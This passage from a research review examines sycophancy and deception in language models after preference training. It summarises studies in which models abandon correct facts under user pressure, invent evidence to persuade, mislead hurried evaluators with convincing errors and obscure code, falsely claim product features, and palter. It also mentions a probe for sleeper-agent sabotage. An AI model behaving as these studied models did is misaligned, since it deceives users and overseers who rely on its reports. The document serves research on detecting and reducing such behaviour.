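The false-belief figures include the 2–8% of cases in which the model didn't know the correct answer to begin with. Few real users would argue this hard for 25 turns, and the results depend heavily on the method. When fixed scripts replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Still, the models stated the correct fact at first in nearly every conversation and gave it up in most of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better than false beliefs because developers train them specifically not to endorse stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches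 them to stand by a fact.

Sycophancy shows no steady trend across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear change with release date. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

The clearest declines come from Anthropic, which worked on the problem directly. Its 2026 study of personal guidance, which Willison (2026) quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of such conversations with Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then included data on personal guidance in the training of Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that the model's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, with improvements in other areas too. Its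 June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 also describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 is the model that collapsed in 74% of the long arguments about false beliefs, so a model can improve on its developer's own measures and still be quite sycophantic under pressure.

### How much was there before preference training

Attributing sycophancy to preference training requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Yao and colleagues did this with 13 versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

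They separated two quantities that earlier studies had mixed together. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

gap = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

The push is how much the claim reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10. The gap is log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.1, so a push of 2.5 changes the answer. If further training raises the correct answer to 0.98 and lowers the suggested one to 0.01, the gap grows to 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model now switches less often, but the user's claim influences it as much as before.

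Every base model moved towards the claim in the prompt. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so much of this shift was not due to deference. But base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, repeated on different models and datasets, the difference had the same direction in base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. Text written by people contains many experts who turn out to be right, so training only to predict text could teach a network to give experts more weight.

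The pattern was different when users objected after the model had answered. When the user merely doubted a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it, but every further-trained model abandoned it more often than its base did at the same level of certainty. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, however. Preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage of training.

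*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models on three tests, including the opinion test from 2022. On that test, the base models sided with the user about 72% of the time and the final models 92–94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. In two of the three models, most of the rise came before preference training. In the third, OLMo 3, the largest rise came after it, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

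Yang and colleagues' base models also gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions 59–78% of the time, which seems to contradict the steadiness Yao and colleagues observed. The objections differed, though. Some of those in Yang and colleagues' study included justifications and citations, which a model might treat as evidence, while a bare "Are you sure?" contains none.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. That is fair for these small models, but they note that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. An open model fine-tuned to imitate those models' answers could inherit the effects of earlier raters' choices, even though nobody compares answers during fine-tuning.

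Preference training can also increase sycophancy without anyone rewarding agreement, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When a user objected to OLMo 3's correct answers to factual questions, the model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage on a different test, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured.

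The DPO data contained almost no sign of a reward for sycophancy. Preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to lie in who wrote the answers. For about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. The reward that best explains such data is

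reward = log(probability under the large model / probability under the small model)

Training on pairs that prefer a large model's answer to a small model's moves a model towards whatever the large one does more than the small one. Here, the large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone brought the trained model's sycophancy rate to 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%. An increase in sycophancy after preference training therefore doesn't by itself show that raters, or anything standing in for them, approved of agreement.

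### The user's belief and the raters' beliefs

Even where raters did reward agreement, it matters whether the model learned to track their approval or the user's. Raters judge answers during training but are absent when the finished model is used, so a feature could track what they would accept only by capturing what people like them generally believe. The user's belief, by contrast, is often stated in the prompt.

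The table shows what a model would name as the capital of Pennsylvania if it followed only the truth, only what most raters believe, or only what the user believes.

| What the user says | Following the truth | Following most raters | Following this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer | Harrisburg | Philadelphia | No guidance |
| "I think it's Philadelphia" | Harrisburg | Philadelphia | Philadelphia |
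| "I think it's Pittsburgh" | Harrisburg | Philadelphia | Pittsburgh |

When the user says "Philadelphia", we cannot tell from the answer whether the model is following raters or the user. Most tests of sycophancy are more like the Pittsburgh case, where the user's error is not a popular one. Yao and colleagues picked the wrong suggestion at random, so it was usually not a popular error, and models followed it anyway. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, an assistant went along with a user who attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, a belief few raters would hold. A model must pick up the user's claim for its answer to change with that claim, and a fixed standard of what people in general accept would not produce the change.

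Changing the prompt can also raise sycophancy without any change in training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Conversations with a different person also raised agreement, so the models were responding partly to social context and not only to facts about the user.

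The simplest explanation is that a model has one feature for whether a statement is true and another for what the user thinks, and that training changes how much each contributes to the answer. That would change the readout, but the truth feature could keep both its response and its function. Several studies that Blank and colleagues cite found separate directions for sycophancy and truth, which fits this explanation.

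The reasoning that some models write out before answering fits it too. Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning at the point where the model gave in to the user. In the conversations about false beliefs, it still contained the correct fact in 50–83% of the cases they could check, depending on the model. In one, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to a model's internal activity, but in these cases the model had evidently not lost the correct answer.

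A truth feature might also respond to the user's claim because the claim is evidence. People are often right about what they assert, and a feature whose function is to track truth should take some account of that. If a false claim misleads the feature, the feature is wrong in that case, but its function has not changed. This explanation fits base models that give more weight to claims from professors than from unreliable strangers. It fits some trained models less well in conversation. Evidence should count for less against a firm answer than against a guess. It did for Qwen2.5's released version, but when a user replied with a specific wrong answer, OLMo 2 always gave up even the correct answers it had been most certain of.

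Training might still have turned a truth feature into one that tracks what the person asking will accept. But such a feature would need information about the user's belief, so the model would have to represent that belief either way. Once it does, the change in readout is enough to explain the sycophantic answer, without assuming that the truth feature's function also changed.

Who does the rating determines how closely the raters' approval matches the user's in training. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects approval from the same person whose beliefs appear in the prompt, so matching those beliefs is a good way to get it. HH-RLHF comes close to this, because its crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. When someone else does the rating, agreeing with the user helps only if the rater shares the user's belief or finds the answer convincing. Sharma and colleagues'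 experiment with misconceptions is the most relevant to this second situation and the closest to the Philadelphia case. A model that has learned the raters' errors should repeat them to a user who has expressed no opinion.

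## Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

A model can win approval by repeating an opinion the user has stated. Even when the user hasn't stated one, the model can win approval by arguing more convincingly for whatever answer it gives. If that answer is wrong, the error becomes harder to catch. Several research groups have trained models to win approval and then checked whether their answers also became more correct.

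### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, first on examples to imitate and then with reinforcement learning. One, built on LLaMA-2, received a passage and a question about it with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder, had to write programs.

The researchers ran the question-answering experiment twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In the programming experiment, the reward for passing the two simplest tests matched the verdicts of hurried human judges quite well. The correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human judge and another. The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness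 was only 0.49.

People then evaluated answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the question answering were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten students judged the programs and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

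| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, in the last row, covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points.

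The first two rows also show roughly where the extra approvals went. If correctness stays the same, an extra approval lowers the evaluators' error rate when the answer is correct and raises it when the answer is wrong. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For questions with the task-specific reward, where evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, the same arithmetic implies that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, as a share of all answers, while approvals of correct ones fell by about 5.

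The evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model's preference training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, not just for a few gullible people.

Training changed the question-answering model's wrong answers. They contained invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training and included plausible statistics afterward. The arguments also became more consistent, whereas before training an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

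The later programs were more tangled, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the tests written for the problem, but its layout was clear enough for an evaluator to find the mistake. The later one passed only 26.8% but passed every test the evaluator thought of.

### A control and a probe

To check whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. People evaluated the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. In question answering, the arguments remained unconvincing because the training hadn't rewarded better ones, and evaluators often chose "unsure". The choice of reward therefore affects how much reinforcement learning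 makes errors more convincing.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They started from a probe that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at telling the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones, where 50% is chance. It needed only two training examples, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The probe's direction is the difference in activity between the two answers.

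Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible and searched for the best layer and settings, but on their own model the probe did barely better than chance. They conclude that a detector that catches deliberate sabotage may fail on a model that misleads people as a side effect of training. That seems right, but the probe's failure is not evidence that the model lacks a representation of truth.

One reason is that the probe's two training examples concern whether the assistant is helpful. In a sleeper agent, the resulting direction may detect the switch to sabotage, but a model that learned to write programs that pass simple tests has no such switch. The model may also not represent the error in a program, since a 7-billion-parameter model can easily fail to predict which of 34 tests its program will fail. Even if it does, the probe may be using the wrong direction, as probes trained on plain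 statements did with Laubrock's negated ones. A better test would be to train a probe on correct and incorrect programs and compare its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

### Stories cut short

The question-answering half of the study has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens during training. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and in 86–88% of cases it was not. Neither reward model saw any of the passage, so neither could check an argument against it.

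A model in this position can only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model they started from, which Wen and colleagues had released, already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They then fixed the set-up by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Preference training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell. The large gain therefore depended on access to the full story.

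Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out intentionally. They argued that real judges cannot check a long article in a few minutes, and that many developers shorten texts during training. The first point is a reasonable argument for limiting what the reward model sees, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer, because raters' lack of time doesn't prevent that model from reading it. Their paper had also presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

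The repaired experiment also has limits. It covered only one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. Its reward model had the whole story and was told to judge whether the answer was correct, so it could judge much better than a person with three minutes. The experiment shows that training on a judge's approval can raise correctness when the judge can check the answers, but it didn't test how training on hurried raters' approval would have changed the same model.

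People in the original study did approve more wrong answers after training. But for most questions, the model had no way of knowing the right answer during training, so its training could hardly have rewarded convincing falsehoods over truths that it knew. The programming result is stronger because cuts affected only about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward depended on running the program. However, a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. Nobody has repeated that experiment without the limit.

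### A sales assistant that has the facts

A cleaner test is to give the model the relevant fact and check whether it reports it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with an online shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, a title that uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. A customer saw three products and asked which had a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant had a private list of product details, where the feature was listed as present, listed as absent, or left unspecified. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer about the cheapest product.

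The table gives the share of cases in which an assistant based on Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present.

| What the assistant's list said | Before training on satisfaction | After training on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A second assistant, based on Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. Its false claims about absent features rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

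The models came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by much the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the feedback instead of people. Playing the customer, it compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service. The simulated customers could not see the product details and judged the service before finding out what they had bought, so a false promise of an OLED screen would please them as much as a true one. The experiment shows what training on approval can do when the judge has no way to check the assistant's claims, but the size of the effect is specific to this simulation.

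To measure indifference to truth, *Machine Bullshit* compares what the assistant claims with what it "believes". The index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief, a number from 0 to 1, and claim, which is either "true" or "false":

r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q × (1 − q))

Here m₁ is the assistant's average belief when it claims "true", m₀ is its average belief when it claims "false", s is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely. The formula ignores the sign of r so that the index is also near 0 for a consistent liar, who claims the opposite of what it believes. An index near 1 means claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. Training on satisfaction raised the index by 0.285.

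That increase may not mean indifference. Suppose an assistant's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5. Then m₁ is 0.75, m₀ is 0.25, s is 0.289 and q is 0.5, which gives an r of 0.87 and an index of 0.13. If the assistant instead claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.1, m₁ becomes 0.55, m₀ becomes 0.05 and q becomes 0.9, so r falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. This increase is larger than the measured one, even though belief still determines every claim and the assistant has only become much more willing to claim "true".

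Before training, the odds that Llama-3-8b would claim a feature were about 52 times as high when its list marked the feature "present" as when it marked it "absent". After training, they were still about 21 times as high. The claims depended less on the list, but much of the change was a general increase in claiming features, whether they were marked present or absent. That increase fits a change in readout, in which the model still has the information but needs less of it before it makes the claim.

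*Machine Bullshit* similarly concludes that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. But the evidence about belief is indirect. The researchers measured belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. That probability is an output, and training could also have changed the readout that produces it. Nobody examined the internal activity of these models, so we don't know whether a truth feature inside them stayed the same.

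Some of the misleading answers contained no falsehood. After training, the assistants paltered far more often, which means they misled people with true statements, such as by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. In the shop, the share of answers with paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points. A feature that perfectly tracked the truth of each sentence would mark every sentence in such an answer as true. Training on approval can therefore make assistants mislead customers without pushing that feature to change.

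### Rewarding persuasion directly

Customer satisfaction depends on belief only indirectly, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded a model for the change in its audience's belief. The model played the prosecutor in cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had a fixed list of evidence to present. A second language model played a juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the juror's final probability minus the initial one.

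The sceptical juror began at a probability of 0.1. Training for 100 steps raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. The number of pieces of evidence the models invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the model also invented evidence in conversations it wasn't trained on, where it tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better.

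Wei and colleagues compared trials of similar difficulty across 8,800 conversations. Misrepresenting evidence and inventing it were both associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were logical appeals. The reward does not distinguish between these methods, so training can settle on whichever is easiest for the model.

The researchers then tested whether the models could identify their own invented claims as false. They collected these claims from different stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were accurate. Models from later stages accepted more of the same false claims. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside one.

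This result comes closest to suggesting that training for persuasion changes a model's own judgement of truth. But the test counted only errors on false claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would give the same result, even if it could still tell true from false as well as before. The test also relied on the model's answers, which may again have changed because the readout changed.

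Wei and colleagues also added training in spotting invented claims. The models became almost perfect at it but kept using about as many dishonest and coercive methods as before. A penalty on those methods cut their use by more than half after 200 steps, but the models hardly improved at recognising invented claims and gained less persuasive power. These results suggest that knowing a claim is false and refraining from making it depend on somewhat different things in these models.

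Both sides of these trials were language models, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model was instructed to persuade the person of a given position, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

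To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in people's opinions. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection). This added 2.3 percentage points to the average change in opinion for two Llama 3.1 models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that had already been through their developers' training, the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less.

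Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to focus on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy, plausibly because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of claims it can support.

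Hackenburg and colleagues show that people can find information convincing without checking it, so many factual claims packed together, some of them false, can be more persuasive than a more careful argument. But they did not set out to imitate ordinary preference training, in which raters usually want a useful answer and don't want to be talked into a political position.

### When approval and correctness rise together

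In the repaired question-answering experiment, training on a judge's approval raised correctness by 23 points. *RLHS* gives a second example, from the same artificial shop that produced the false promises. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer, with 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable product scored the lowest available price for one divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. When simulated customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing.

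The researchers then had each simulated customer judge the service only after choosing a product and learning whether it had the required feature. With this later feedback, satisfaction and value rose together. The first assistant had falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, but the second correctly said that none did. The second assistant also did better on TruthfulQA, although it was trained only on shopping. People in an online study were more satisfied with it and made better purchases.

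Both assistants learned from judgements about which conversation was better, and no rule rewarded either of them for telling the truth. The second set of judgements came from customers who knew the outcome. When raters know the facts, or learn them before they judge, honesty can become the easiest way to win their approval.

An opponent may serve the same purpose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied judges who answered questions about stories they could not read in full. Models argued for the answers, and a tool showed the judges whether quotations came from the story. When two models argued for opposite answers, more persuasive debaters led the judges to more correct answers. A debater with an opponent has to defend each claim, and false claims are harder to defend. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific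 reward model on human judgements collected for that project, but their language model argued alone, and nobody checked its quotations during training.

Debate does not always help. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. A debater can expose an opponent's error only if the judge can recognise the better argument, and a popular misconception could mislead the judge about both sides. If the judge firmly believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the debater who argues for Harrisburg needs evidence that the judge will trust.

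### From selected answers to features

These experiments make it fairly certain that rewarding approval can produce more convincing errors when judges cannot check the answers. They don't establish that this is the usual result of preference training. The clearest increases in falsehood come from small models and simulated judges, and giving the judge better information reversed the effect in both cases where researchers tried it.

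Pressure to persuade can make a model's answers less accurate without changing what its truth features track. Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasion by choosing among finished replies and by changing instructions. Both methods made conversations less accurate, though neither alters a model's parameters, so neither can give a feature a new function. Training does alter parameters, but the same fall in accuracy could come from a truth feature that has less influence on the answer, from a separate feature for what an audience will find convincing, or from a truth feature that now tracks acceptability.

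Some of the experiments could hardly have tested the last possibility. If the story is missing or the product list leaves a product feature unspecified, a truth feature has little to respond to, and the model learns to sound convincing without having the answer. Better tests gave the model the relevant facts, such as a list showing that a product lacked the feature or a fixed record of the evidence in a trial. In those cases, a truth feature that had come to track acceptability should lead the model to treat convincing falsehoods as true even when the task doesn't involve persuading anyone.

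The Old Bailey models accepted more invented claims outside the trial as training went on. Re-functioning would produce this, but so would a general readiness to answer "true". To distinguish the two, researchers could present equally plausible true and invented claims to models from each stage of training, and measure both the answers and the internal activity. If only the answers shifted towards "true" while a probe could still separate the claims, the change would be in the readout. If the internal activity grouped convincing inventions with real evidence, the case for re-functioning would be much stronger.

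## How a training history can give a feature a function

Even a result like that would show only what a feature responds to. To say that its function has changed, we need an account of how part of a network gets a function. The most developed accounts come from philosophers trying to explain how a state of an animal's brain can be about something outside it.

### Why representation might depend on history

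These accounts belong to teleosemantics, the view that a state represents whatever its function is to carry information about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this view to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their position, an internal state must stand in the right causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A successful probe is evidence of the informational relation but not of the history of selection.

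The history matters because a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that a cat is there. If a belief were about whatever causes it, Joan's would be about "a cat or a small fox", and it would be true. Every other apparent error would be true for the same reason. Functions avoid this problem because a part can fail to do what it is supposed to do. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so.

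### The frog that snaps at flies

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are often flies, but it will also snap at similar things it can't eat. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual system has made a mistake in those cases.

Karen Neander bases her answer on what causes the visual state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that the frog's ancestors had, and their eyes detected size, darkness and movement but not nutritional value. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is correct even when the thing is inedible. It can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus attacks an experimenter's hand because its visual state misrepresents the hand.

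For Ruth Millikan, what the state represents depends on the mechanism that uses it. The function of the frog's prey-catching mechanism is to provide food, and it normally succeeds only when the visual state coincides with food. The state therefore represents frog food, and it is false when something inedible triggers it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) generalizes this kind of view. If a mechanism responds to a state with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve an end E, then the state represents the condition under which B achieves E.

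Papineau gives the example of the call vervet monkeys use to warn of eagles. Other monkeys respond by looking up, so the call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most calls. A needless glance does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. By the same reasoning, a truth feature could be wrong about many statements and still have the function of tracking truth, if training kept it because of the cases it got right.

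Preference training might change how a language model's later layers use a feature without changing how its earlier layers produce it. On Papineau's view, this could change what the feature represents even if its response, as measured by a probe, stayed the same, but on a view like Neander's it would not.

Neander's theory is about perception, but extending it to language models raises doubt about whether base models have features whose function is to track truth. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer but remain the most likely next word, so a network that only predicts text would have no error to correct. The function of its "truth feature" might then be only to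 respond to patterns in text that usually accompany truth, as the frog's visual state responds to the look of a fly. In that case, preference training could not take away the feature's truth-tracking function, because it would not have had one.

However, predicting text may sometimes require a model to track the truth. In another example from the paper, a base model imitates someone who is bad at geography by starting from the real capital and then moving to a plausible error. Separating true statements from false ones improved the predictions of the one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, which is some evidence that training can favour starting from the truth. But the paper notes that a base model could also rely directly on which words occur together, and "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Different base models, or different features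 in one model, may therefore have started with different functions.

### Learning as a source of functions

Behaviours can also acquire functions during an animal's life. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, whatever evolution contributed. For Shea, an outcome is a "stabilised function" if producing it in the past helped the behaviour to persist, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback or keeping an organism alive. Shea's theory of representation also requires the outcome to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions.

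Preference training resembles the child's situation, with a rater's approval in place of the smile, but deciding whether training stabilises approval or truth takes a separate argument. Shea assigns functions to what a whole system does, and an internal state gets its content by helping to explain how the system succeeds. For a language model, one would therefore first work out what training stabilised the model to do, and then ask what a particular feature represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* concludes that a model can acquire a new task in RLHF. Pretraining reinforces likely continuations of a text, whereas in RLHF people's judgements of what an answer says affect which answers the model gives.

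### Whether gradient descent is selection

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the training objective and then adjusts all the parameters to improve it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this is a form of artificial selection. Arrangements of parameters that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do in evolution.

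They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent is directed, but think the difference is irrelevant because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. One of Shea's examples supports this view. People wearing goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left reach too far to the left at first, then adjust over repeated attempts until they hit the target. These adjustments are a clear case of learning from feedback, even though they depend on the error and are not random.

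A more serious difference is that training usually modifies a single network, not a population of competing networks. Bourrat (2021) quotes a definition by Justin Garson on which a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it spread or survive better than the alternatives in a population. *Functions and Populations* (2024) describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing.

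A network may contain something like a population. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned a form of addition. It memorised answers at first and later developed a general method. The two methods coexisted until further training removed the parts that did the memorising. It is less clear whether parts of a network count as individuals in the required sense, because they overlap and share parameters.

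Preference training with reinforcement learning has a more obvious population, the answers that the model generates, and it makes answers with high rewards more likely. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change in a behaviour, Cov(g, w) / avg(w), also appears in the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait, with fitness in place of the exponentiated reward. Answers therefore undergo selection almost literally. Features are selected only through their effects on answers, so establishing a feature's function requires knowing what it contributed to the answers that training favoured.

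Some theories of function don't require a population. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) assigns a function to an item that is a copy of earlier items and exists because they performed that function. Each training step produces a slightly altered copy of the network, so a feature that survives because its earlier versions improved the answers seems to qualify. Shea's theory requires only systematic feedback, which both pretraining and preference training supply. Treating training as a source of functions is therefore reasonable, although a definition that requires competing individuals would exclude some of it.

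### When later training stops supporting an old function

Pretraining and later preference training may have favoured a feature in a chat assistant for different reasons. Similarly, selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' and emus' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers and an emu's vestigial wings no longer have that function. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths concluded that functions depend on recent selection.

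*Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) explains how and why some philosophers define a part's function by recent selection. Parts often start out doing something other than what they do now. The organs some eels use to stun prey may have started as organs for sensing it, and feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. On a simplified version of Godfrey-Smith's definition, a part has the function F if it exists now partly because selection in the recent past favoured similar parts for doing F. A feature can therefore lose the function of tracking truth, even if its response stays the same, when tracking truth no longer helps to explain why the feature is still there.

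For Griffiths, the recent period that determines a trait's function must be long enough that a useless trait would probably have begun to degenerate. By this standard, preference training can end the old function of a language model's feature only if it lasts long enough to erode a feature that contributes nothing. If it is shorter, the relevant history still includes pretraining. Researchers could estimate the time required by measuring how quickly features decay when they have no effect on the reward. Without such an estimate, the stable truth directions that Du and colleagues found could mean either that preference training maintained the features or that it was too brief to damage them.

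Schwartz objects that many useful traits may persist without recent selection for their usefulness. Selection requires variation, and a trait may not have varied lately. Selection may also preserve a trait for a different effect. For example, most mice bred without a gene called Syk died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its role in blood vessels, although the gene is also important to the immune system. Similarly, training might preserve a truth feature because the parameters that produce it also do something unrelated.

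Under Schwartz's alternative, the "continuing usefulness" account, a part has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at any time in the past and doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. For a model, the nearest equivalent of that contribution is a better score in training. A truth feature would then keep its old function as long as tracking truth still helped the model score well, even if preference training had never corrected an error in the feature.

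### Whether the distance penalty selects a feature again

Most preference training penalises a model for moving away from the model it started from. If a truth feature survives only because of this penalty, it is unclear whether training has selected it again or merely left it in place.

At the start of training the distance is zero, and the penalty has no effect until the model's answers begin to change. If nothing ever disturbs the answers that depend on the feature, the penalty never restores them. Schwartz describes this kind of case, in which a trait persists because it has not varied. If other updates disturb those answers and the penalty pulls them back, the process is more like natural selection removing harmful mutations. Godfrey-Smith's definition requires selection that actually happened, so the feature would have to undergo such a disturbance. Griffiths also counts selection that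 would have acted if the mutation rate had not fallen below the expected level.

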